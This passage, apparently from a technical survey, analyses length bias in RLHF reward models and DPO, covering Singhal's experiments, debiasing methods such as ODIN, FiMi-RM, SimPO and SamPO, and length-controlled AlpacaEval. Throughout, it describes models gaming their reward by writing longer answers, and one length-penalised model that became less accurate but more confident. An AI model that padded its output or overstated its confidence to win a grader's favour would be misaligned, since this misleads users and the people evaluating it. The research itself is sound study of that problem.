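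|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Open questions that need a paragraph or more | Human raters | 19,600 | 169 tokens |
| RLCD | Conversations with an assistant | A model prompted to write one good and one bad answer | 40,000 | 45 tokens |
| Stack | Technical questions from Stack Exchange | Upvotes | 100,000 | 236 tokens |

PPO increased the average answer length on every dataset, from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 59 to 94 on RLCD and from 203 to 257 on Stack. The software stopped each answer at about 256 tokens, so nearly all the Stack answers must have reached the limit.

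To compare quality, the team used AlpacaFarm, a panel of twelve simulated raters built on OpenAI models. The raters compared the PPO and SFT models' answers to 500 prompts per dataset. They preferred PPO's answers 58% of the time on WebGPT and Stack and 63% on RLCD.

### Comparing answers of similar length

The reward model's scores rose as well. This could mean that the answers got better, or only that they got longer, since longer answers had always scored well. To find out which, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average score in each bucket before and after PPO.

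A hypothetical example has 100 answers before training and 100 after, with each set divided into a short bucket and a long one. Short answers score 1 on average and long ones score 3 at both stages.

| | Short answers | Long answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 1.4 |
| After training | 20 | 80 | 2.6 |

The average score rises by 1.2, although neither bucket has improved. If the average score for long answers had also risen, from 3 to 3.2, the overall average would have risen by 1.36. Each bucket contains half of the 200 answers, so the average gain within buckets would be 0.1, or 7% of the overall rise.

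The same calculation on the real answers gave these results:

| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rise in reward | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Rise within length buckets | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Share not due to length | 2% | 27% | 53% |
| Share not due to length, with a stronger KL penalty | 15% | 19% | 57% |

The 2% figure is not very reliable, because PPO lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few buckets contained answers from both stages. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, so the last row is a fairer comparison, and length still accounted for more than 80% of the gain there on WebGPT and RLCD. Stack answers were already close to the length limit before PPO, so they could gain little reward by getting longer.

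### A reward that only counts tokens

Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model and rewarded length directly:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\text{len}(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $L$ is the target length, which the team set to 156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. A WebGPT answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. The reward depends only on length, so a correct answer and a nonsensical one with the same number of tokens score the same.

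The table shows how often the simulated raters preferred each method's answers to the SFT model's, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

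With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the first two rows are statistically indistinguishable. Training with a reward model built from tens of thousands of preferences produced no larger gain than rewarding length alone.

The last two rows show that raters did not simply pick longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer texts than the length-only reward, but these barely beat ordinary SFT answers on RLCD and lost to them on WebGPT. Removing the KL penalty also produced longer answers with lower win rates. On WebGPT, the length-only reward added just 18 tokens to the average answer, and its answers still won 56% of comparisons.

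Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repeating a sentence is an easy way to add tokens, but the SFT model gives such text a low probability, so the penalty discourages it. The model then has to reach the target another way, such as by adding more description. They did not test this directly. A target length might also help by eliminating answers that were far too short. On Stack, all four methods did about equally well, so the raters there may really have favoured length.

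Simulated raters, not people, judged these answers. The raters could have been biased toward longer answers, so a win rate of 58% doesn't establish that standard PPO improved the answers either.

### Remedies and their costs

The team tried seven ways to stop the growth, four that changed PPO and three that changed the reward model's training data. The percentages below are win rates against standard PPO, so anything under 50% is a loss. A dash means training failed or the paper gives no result.

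| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty three times as strong | 45% (120) | 43% (97) | 45% (250) |
| Rewards rescaled using recent batches | 49% (128) | 41% (82) | 46% (249) |
| Penalty for length | – | 44% (72) | – |
| No training on long answers | 48% (127) | – | – |
| Preference data balanced by length | – | 44% (82) | 57% (148) |
| Mismatched pairs added to the data | 49% (139) | 44% (112) | 58% (256) |
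| Only pairs the reward model found difficult | 44% (141) | 50% (97) | 44% (244) |

None of the four changes to PPO brought the answers back to their original length, and the stricter ones often stopped the model from learning. But on WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 and lowered the win rate by one point, which is within the margin of error. The roughly 100 tokens it removed had apparently added little that the raters valued.

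Balancing the data by length, as *ChatGLM-RLHF* later did, attacks the problem closer to its source. The team balanced each dataset by discarding surplus pairs, which had a large effect on the reward models:

| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Reward model's accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 80% | 70% |
| Reward model's accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 73.1% | 61.9% |
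| Correlation of score with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of score with length, balanced data | −0.13 | 0.62 | −0.09 |

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score, and guessing would get 50%. On WebGPT, balancing removed the preference for length and left the reward model barely more accurate than guessing. This suggests that the original model had learned little besides length.

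The loss of accuracy has two other partial explanations. Balancing must discard at least about 11% of the WebGPT pairs and 26% of the RLCD pairs, which leaves less data to learn from. The held-out pairs were also still unbalanced, so a model that scored longer answers higher still had an unfair advantage on the test.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to the quality of the final language model. On Stack, the balanced reward model was eight points less accurate, but the language model trained with it won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model before PPO. No other remedy both improved the answers and made them shorter than the SFT model's.

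Adding mismatched pairs was the only change that didn't reduce accuracy. In these pairs, a rejected answer to the right question is ranked above a preferred answer to a different question, so the reward model has to take relevance into account. The correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, but the trained models still wrote 256 tokens on Stack and 112 on RLCD, about as many as standard PPO or more.

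### How a small imbalance became a strong bias

The reward model's scores followed length surprisingly closely, given that WebGPT's raters preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs. On RLCD, the correlation persisted even after balancing. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data and recorded the gap between the two scores in each training pair.

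For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model never learned to tell the answers apart. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, so the model's confident predictions tended to be right when the raters had chosen the longer answer and wrong when they had chosen the shorter one. The model seems to learn a preference for length from a small number of easy pairs, and too little from the difficult majority to offset it.

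A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate. Changing the reward model's goal from recognising helpful answers to recognising harmless ones made more difference. Its scores then had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because a short refusal is often harmless, and PPO with that reward model did not lengthen the answers. The growth in length therefore comes mainly from the preferences and what the reward model learns from them, and PPO only amplifies the effect. DPO also lengthened the answers on all three datasets.

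### When a longer answer is better

A 59-token answer can easily leave out something the user needs, so a rater can reasonably prefer a fuller one. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) raise this point about their own work in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. People tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and some users explicitly ask for detail, so the correct correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

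The bucket analysis attributes every gain from moving to a longer bucket to length, including gains from useful new information. If longer WebGPT answers were better, part of the 98% attributed to length was a real improvement. But the run with rescaled rewards did about as well with little more than half the tokens, so it is unlikely that most of the added text was valuable.

The benefit of length also depends on the task. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports a summarisation test of two models, one trained with a KL penalty and one without. The model with the penalty wrote 51-token summaries and won 58% of comparisons, while the other wrote 220-token summaries and won 42%.

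The answers in Singhal's experiment were all shorter than a typical page, so the experiment doesn't show whether a report should have 3,000 words or 6,000. But a reward model that favors longer answers even at 100 tokens is risky to use for scoring reports of either length.

### Separating length from quality

Several later methods train one part of the reward model to capture length, then discard that part. Shen and colleagues trained two networks together on the same preference pairs, a main one with seven billion parameters and a small one with 560 million. They added random noise to the small network's input, which obscures a text's meaning but not its length. The method, called a product of experts, multiplies the two networks' outputs. When length in the small network already accounts for a preference, the main network gains little from learning to use length too. Only the main network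 supplies rewards during reinforcement learning.

With Alpaca, a chat model based on Llama, this shortened the answers by 15% compared with standard PPO. Human raters preferred the new model 57% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. However, the correlation between score and length in the Llama version of the reward model fell only from 0.28 to 0.22.

*ODIN* (2024) has a single network with two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Their sum has to predict which answer people preferred, and an additional loss pushes the two apart:

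$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r^Q, \text{len})\big| - \rho(r^L, \text{len})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score has no linear correlation with length. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score, $r^Q$. In tests that compared answers of equal length, this worked better than subtracting a penalty for each token. A stronger KL penalty also limited the growth in length, but it lowered the win rate because the model stayed closer to its SFT version.

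A correlation coefficient can miss a bias that doesn't follow a straight line. Zhao and colleagues found that their reward model's scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. Their method, FiMi-RM, trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, whatever the shape of the curve. It then trains the reward model to make its scores uncorrelated with those predictions while still ranking the preference pairs. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps.

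To show the effect, they split the held-out pairs by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. These are the accuracies of reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B:

| | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

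A model that ranked answers only by length would score 100% in the middle column and 0% in the last one. Overall accuracy hides this difference because people preferred the longer answer in 58% of the pairs. With Gemma 2, the standard model was right on 47.6% of the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, which is worse than guessing. FiMi-RM raised this to 66.4%.

The benefit carried over to the language models. Zhao and colleagues relabelled 8,000 preference pairs with each reward model and trained Qwen2.5-7B on each set of labels with DPO. The model trained on FiMi-RM's labels wrote answers averaging 174 tokens, compared with 254 for the standard reward model and 244 for ODIN. Its length-adjusted win rate against the SFT model was 62.2%, compared with 58.6% and 58.9%. Zhao and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison might find a smaller lead.

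*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) goes further than removing a correlation or a fitted curve. It groups answers into bins by length and penalises the reward model for any difference in score distribution between the bins. The paper's plots show better results than a length penalty, and the reward model's top-ranked answers became shorter as the constraint was strengthened. If long answers in the data really are better, the method would remove that difference too.

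Newer papers report even lower correlations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.49 to 0.12 on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, without telling the model which biases to avoid. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), the average score for mathematical answers varied little with length (standard deviation 0.03 across length groups). *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects an existing reward model while it is running, adjusting for superficial features such as length and the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and pieces of bold text.

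### Length bias in 2026

These methods have not solved the problem, partly because current reward models can be biased toward either longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* found both biases, using school mathematics problems to separate correctness from length. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model without length bias would choose each correct version over the wrong answer equally often.

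| | Concise correct answer chosen | Wordy correct answer chosen | Wordy answer chosen, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older model) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when they were similar in length, so its 83.7% came from length alone. The other three scored 7 to 25 points lower when the correct answer was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

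The correction in the last column needs no retraining. The researchers averaged the reward model's internal states separately for wordy and concise answers, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents wordiness, and removed each new state's component in that direction. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, this recovered most of the loss. Average accuracy across five reward models on RewardBench 2, a general test, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

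The direction of the bias can also depend on the test. Skywork-Llama-8B penalised wordy mathematics, but on RewardBench 2 its scores had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, if the longer answers were better. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), every reward model favoured the longer of two short descriptions in a test of moral judgement. Each extra token multiplied the odds of choosing a description by 1.07 to 1.15, so ten extra tokens would multiply them by about two to four. The descriptions were nearly equal in length, so the bias barely affected the models' accuracy.

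Correcting for length can also cause a new problem, even when it shortens responses as intended. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B using GRPO with a modern reward model, subtracting a penalty for each token. The average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty left both accuracy and confidence unchanged. A likely reason is that reward models already tend to score expressions of doubt lower, and the penalty discouraged them further because they take up tokens.

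Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that adjusts rewards after scoring. Across all prompts together, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now tended to give shorter ones higher rewards, and three of the four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. The same-prompt result matters more because training and selection both compare answers to the same prompt.

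They surveyed 30 published papers on reducing bias, and none had measured enough to rule out this kind of substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a language model or select its answers, and then checking the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of the output.

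## A length penalty inside direct preference optimisation

Most corrections for length bias change a reward model, which DPO doesn't have. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with DPO produced responses far longer than the preferred ones in the training data. To correct this, they added a fixed penalty for each token to the DPO loss.

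### Growth beyond the preference data

Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two public datasets of human preferences. In HH, a set of conversations with an assistant, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. In TL;DR, a set of short summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of 8%. Despite these small differences, the model's responses after DPO were about twice as long as those in the data. They were longest with a low $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference model.

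Part of the cause may be that DPO's scores, $s_w$ and $s_l$, are sums over tokens. If training has raised the log-probability of each token by 0.01 on average, a 300-token response scores 3 and a 100-token response scores 1, even if they are equally good.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, tested this by training a 13-billion-parameter model on each of two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred response was always the longer one in the first set and the shorter one in the second. The model averaged 49.7 on five general benchmarks before DPO, 51.0 after training on the longer responses, and 40.6 after training on the shorter ones. Training on the shorter ones also cut its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 37 to 6.

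Lu and colleagues argue that long preferred responses get inflated scores and therefore larger updates. But inflated scores don't imply larger updates, because DPO gives less weight to a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. A long response can still have a larger effect because each of its tokens adds to the update.

Park and colleagues measured how the reward implied by the trained model, $\beta s$, varied with response length. Among responses from the dataset, the two had little or no correlation. Among responses the model generated, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. Park and colleagues concluded that DPO, like an ordinary reward model, goes wrong on text unlike its training data. That is plausible, but some of the correlation is automatic. A model's own responses consist largely of tokens to which it now assigns a higher probability than the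 reference model does, so the average token adds to the sum and longer responses get higher totals whatever they contain.

### Deriving the penalty

The derivation follows the one for ordinary DPO. Write $|y|$ for the number of tokens in a response and $\alpha$ for the cost of each token. The first step subtracts this cost from the reward in the usual objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

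The known best solution still applies, with $r - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.01 and $\beta$ at 0.1, each extra token multiplies the probability of a response by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90, unless it also raises the reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \alpha|y| + c(x)$$

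where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. As in ordinary DPO, it cancels when the reward of one response is subtracted from that of the other. With the model being trained in place of $\pi^*$, the difference is

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta(s_w - s_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

The last step puts this into the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta(s_w - s_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)\Big]$$

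The plus sign is correct, even though it means a longer preferred response makes the loss smaller. Training can't change the new term. When the preferred response is longer, the term already accounts for part of the preference, which leaves less for the model to learn.

The effect is easiest to see in the weight that multiplies each pair's update, $\sigma\big(-\beta(s_w - s_l) - \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$. At the start of training the model equals the reference model, so $s_w$ and $s_l$ are both zero. For two responses of 300 and 200 tokens and an $\alpha$ of 0.01, the weights are:

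| | Length term | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.50 |
| Penalty, longer response preferred | +1 | 0.27 |
| Penalty, shorter response preferred | −1 | 0.73 |

At this setting, 100 extra tokens lower the reward by one point, and a one-point lead corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. If raters preferred the 300-token response 73% of the time, the penalty would cancel their preference and the model would learn to favour neither response. An average HH pair differs by only four tokens, which changes the weight from 0.50 to 0.49, so nearly all the effect comes from pairs with large differences in length.

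### Results on short answers

The penalty kept average lengths much closer to those of the SFT model. GPT-4 compared 256 responses from each version with the preferred responses in the data. At the same $\beta$, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on HH and slightly lowered it on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant.

The paper's headline gain of up to 20% comes from a different comparison. Ordinary DPO also produces shorter responses when $\beta$ is high. Park and colleagues compared ordinary runs with a $\beta$ of 0.5 to penalised runs with a lower $\beta$ and the same average response length. The penalised runs had win rates close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR. The penalty is therefore a better way to limit length than a high $\beta$, but it didn't make answers 20% better than the best ordinary DPO run's.

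The penalty also changed the course of training. On HH, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass over the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length kept growing. With the penalty, length barely rose at first and the win rate improved steadily over two passes. The final penalised model had a higher win rate than the ordinary DPO model, with answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly exploits the judge's bias toward longer answers and then learns little else.

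A shorter answer can still be wrong. In one printed example, a user asks whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The ordinary DPO model rambles for about 120 words, suggesting renting one at a petrol station and praising the reduction in plastic packaging. The penalised model answers in 40 words but says twice that 2.5 years' driving experience is required, which looks invented. GPT-4 preferred the penalised model's answer to the one in the dataset.

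The effect was much smaller in a test with another model, Phi-2, trained on UltraFeedback. The average answer shrank from 276 tokens to 269, and the score on MT-Bench rose from 6.48 to 6.50 out of 10.

### Win rates adjusted for length

GPT-4's own preference for longer answers makes all of these win rates hard to interpret. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to remove it from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 requests. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. A statistical model then predicts the judge's choices from three terms:

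$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(a \;+\; \phi\,\tanh\!\big(d/\text{std}(d)\big) \;+\; b\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the difference in general strength between the tested model and the baseline, and $d$ is the difference in length between their answers. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1 and −1, so beyond some point extra length has little effect. The last term allows for requests that are harder for one model than for the other. After fitting $a$, $\phi$ and $b$, the method sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. For example, if the length term is 0.6 and the other two add up to 0.2, the chance of winning drops from 69% to 55%.

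The baseline model's ordinary win rate against itself is 50% by definition. Asking it for as much detail as possible raised this to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%. Correcting for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

The correction also changed the rankings. These are some of the entries from March 2024:

| | Average characters | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
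|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | down 12 |

Open models with preference training lost the most places, which suggests that they had benefited from the judge's bias. The new ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

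Length-controlled win rates estimate how often a judge would prefer one model's answers to another's if both had the same length. This adjustment suits short questions that either model could answer in a paragraph, but for a request for 5,000 words, it would discount much of what the user asked for. It can also remove credit for useful content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) separates a win rate into the amount of information in an answer, which depends on length, and qualities such as correctness, which don't.

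### Averaging, sampling and discounting tokens

Several later methods change how the loss counts tokens instead of adding a cost. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced in *SimPO*, uses the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

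The constant $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred response should lead. Meng and colleagues tuned SimPO, ordinary DPO and Park's penalty separately for four starting models and compared them on AlpacaEval:

| | Characters: DPO | Park's penalty | SimPO | Length-controlled win rate: DPO | Park's penalty | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, after basic SFT | 1,477 | 1,335 | 1,868 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% |
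| Mistral, public chat version | 1,808 | 1,784 | 2,193 | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3, after basic SFT | 1,585 | 1,529 | 1,795 | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3, public chat version | 1,883 | 1,854 | 1,825 | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

Park's penalty shortened the answers by 1% to 10% and hardly changed the win rates. SimPO had the best win rates, but its answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three of the four cases. SimPO's averaging removes an incentive to write more, but it doesn't necessarily make answers shorter.

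SimPO still depended heavily on averaging. Without it, the first Mistral model wrote long, repetitive answers averaging 2,345 characters, and its length-controlled win rate fell to 11.9%. Adding the same averaging to DPO raised that model's win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% but lowered the chat version's from 26.8% to 21.7%. Meng and colleagues point out that preferred responses tended to be longer than rejected ones in the first model's training data, but were about as long in the chat version's.

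Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, keeps DPO's sums but takes them over the same number of tokens in each response. For responses of 300 and 200 tokens, it picks 200 tokens at random from the longer one and uses all 200 of the shorter one. This reversed most of the damage from training on the pairs in which the shorter response was always preferred, raising the benchmark average from 40.6 to 49.7. In the comparison below, the first two columns give win rates against the SFT model, and the last gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

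| | HH, Pythia-2.8B | TL;DR, Pythia-2.8B | AlpacaEval, Tulu2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% (250) | 61% (54) | 15.0% (372) |
| Park's penalty | 69% (246) | 58% (47) | 13.4% (250) |
| SimPO | 79% (15) | 33% (32) | 7.8% (336) |
| SamPO | 83% (113) | 66% (70) | 17.6% (339) |

SamPO did best in all three tests, although its TL;DR summaries were longer than DPO's. Park's penalty, which had worked well on HH in the original study, barely shortened the answers here.

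SimPO's answers on HH shrank to 15 tokens. In one example, the dataset's preferred response offered to send some links, while SimPO's was just "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, so answers that are too short can also get a high win rate. These results may be unfair to SimPO, because Lu and colleagues used nearly the same training settings for every method, and Meng and colleagues had found that careful tuning was essential.

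Human annotators judged 78% of a 72-billion-parameter model's responses acceptable after SamPO training, compared with 72% after DPO and 70% before either.

LD-DPO, a "desensitised" version from 2024, reduces the influence of the extra tokens without dropping them at random. It counts each response in full up to the length of the shorter one and multiplies the contribution of every later token by a factor between 0 and 1, where 1 gives ordinary DPO. With a factor of 0.5, the last 100 tokens of the 300-token response count as much as 50 fully counted tokens.

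### Stated limits and short solutions

None of these losses accounts for the length a user requested. Length-instruction fine-tuning, also from 2024, does so by adding a word limit to the prompt and reversing a preference pair if the preferred response breaks the limit and the rejected one doesn't. Suppose the preferred response has 300 words and the rejected one 200. A limit of 350 words leaves the pair unchanged, but a limit of 250 makes the shorter response the preferred one, so the same two texts can train the model to write more or less depending on the prompt. However, a maximum doesn't train a model to reach a given length, and reaching it is the usual difficulty in long writing.

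In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used preference pairs to make the working of reasoning models as short as possible. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 1,389 mathematics problems and kept only the problems that the model solved all 16 times. The shortest solution became the preferred response and the longest the rejected one. Both are correct, so length is the main difference between them.

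The length controlled preference optimization (LCPO) loss is the preference term from Suri's I-ORPO, $\log(1 + o_l/o_w)$, without the SFT term. LCPO compares the odds of two responses to the same request, whereas I-ORPO compares the odds of the same text under two instructions.

About 400 pairs and 50 training steps were enough to halve the output of a seven-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, its output fell from 4,223 tokens to 2,033 and its accuracy from 92.2% to 91.4%. Across six mathematics benchmarks, its output shrank by 54% and its accuracy fell by an average of 0.3 points. Accuracy fell most on the difficult AIME problems, from 51.5% to 48.8%.

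With the same pairs, DPO shortened outputs on MATH-500 by 33% and SimPO shortened them by 11%. The comparison with SimPO isn't quite fair, because SimPO trained for the same 50 steps at a tenth of LCPO's learning rate.

Preferring the shortest solution is safe here because its final answer can be checked, but long prose has no equivalent of a correct final answer. Hong and colleagues also trained the model on problems it had never solved, where even the preferred solutions were wrong. Its output on MATH-500 still shrank by 26%, with accuracy almost unchanged at 92.0%. The model had mainly learned from the pairs to write less. In an essay, a model trained this way could cut evidence as readily as padding.

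### When the user wants a long text

Park's penalty per token is the same whatever length the prompt asks for. In a pair for a 6,000-word request, the preferred text might have 5,000 words and the rejected one 3,000. The difference is about 3,000 tokens, so an $\alpha$ of 0.01 gives a length term of 30, and the pair's weight at the start of training is practically zero. If the 3,000-word text is preferred instead, the weight is practically 1 and stays high until the model strongly favours that text. The penalty therefore effectively discards the pairs that would train the model to write enough and gives full weight to those that train it to stop early.

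A smaller $\alpha$ solves this only for long texts. At 0.0003, the length term for the same pair is 0.9 and its weight is 0.29. But two chat answers that differ by 100 tokens get a term of 0.03 and a weight of 0.49, so the penalty would hardly affect them. LongWriter-DPO was trained on chat pairs and long pairs together, and no single $\alpha$ would suit both.

Averaging and down-sampling avoid this problem because neither applies a fixed penalty per token, but both have weaknesses with long texts. SimPO's averaging gives each token less weight as the response gets longer, and similar averaging hurt long outputs in LongWriter's SFT. SamPO's down-sampling would ignore half the tokens in a 10,000-token response paired with a 5,000-token one, so it might miss the page that contains a contradiction.

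The derivation itself doesn't require a cost on length. Park and colleagues note that it works for other costs too, although they tested only this one. If $L$ is the length target in tokens, the cost could be the distance from it, which changes the extra term in the loss to

$$\alpha\Big(\big||y_w| - L\big| - \big||y_l| - L\big|\Big)$$

For the 6,000-word request, $L$ is about 9,000 tokens. The preferred text falls 1,500 tokens short and the rejected one 4,500, so with an $\alpha$ of 0.0003 the term is −0.9. The pair's weight is then 0.71, compared with 0.29 under the plain penalty. Dividing each distance by $L$ would put chat answers and reports on the same scale. Many requests don't state a length, though, so a developer would first have to estimate how much the user wants to read.

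## LongWriter-Zero: reinforcement learning for long writing

LongWriter-Zero makes such an estimate for every request. Wu and colleagues released the model in 2025 and published the study at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The model learned through GRPO from the scores its own attempts received, without long example responses to copy.

Wu and colleagues avoided SFT because examples written by existing models can be no better than what those models can already write, and because the SFT loss doesn't measure whether the whole text is coherent.

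LongWriter-Zero starts from Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model without chat training. The training requests came from two public chat logs, and another model, QwQ-32B, selected those that needed long, high-quality answers. During training, a response could have up to 14,000 tokens, or about 9,300 words. The method needs no annotated or synthetic example responses, but people labelled the preference pairs used for one of the rewards, so the abstract's claim that it needs no annotated or synthetic data is too broad.

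### Three rewards for each response

The length reward depends on a range of word counts that QwQ-32B predicts from the request. If the user states a number, the range is that number plus or minus 10%. Otherwise, QwQ-32B estimates the length from what the user needs. For example, the range is 800 to 1,000 words for a high school essay, and 400 to 800 for a question about how to start writing a thesis, because the user wants advice rather than the thesis itself. The upper limit of the range can't exceed 12,000 words.

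If $n$ is the number of words in the response and the range runs from $L_{\text{lower}}$ to $L_{\text{upper}}$, the reward is

$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L_{\text{lower}} \le n \le L_{\text{upper}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{n}{L_{\text{lower}}} & \text{if } n < L_{\text{lower}} \\[8pt] \dfrac{L_{\max} - n}{L_{\max} - L_{\text{upper}}} & \text{if } n > L_{\text{upper}} \end{cases}$$

A request for 3,000 words has a range of 2,700 to 3,300:

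| Words written | Calculation | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500/2,700 | 0.19 |
| 900 | 900/2,700 | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 2,000/2,700 | 0.74 |
| 3,000 | within the range | 1 |
| 6,000, if $L_{\max}$ is 9,300 | 3,300/6,000 | 0.55 |
| 6,000, if $L_{\max}$ is 12,000 | 6,000/8,700 | 0.69 |

Wu and colleagues don't give the value of $L_{\max}$, so the last two rows use the approximate cap during training and the highest permitted upper end. With the larger value, writing twice the requested length is penalized less than writing half of it, which scores 0.56.

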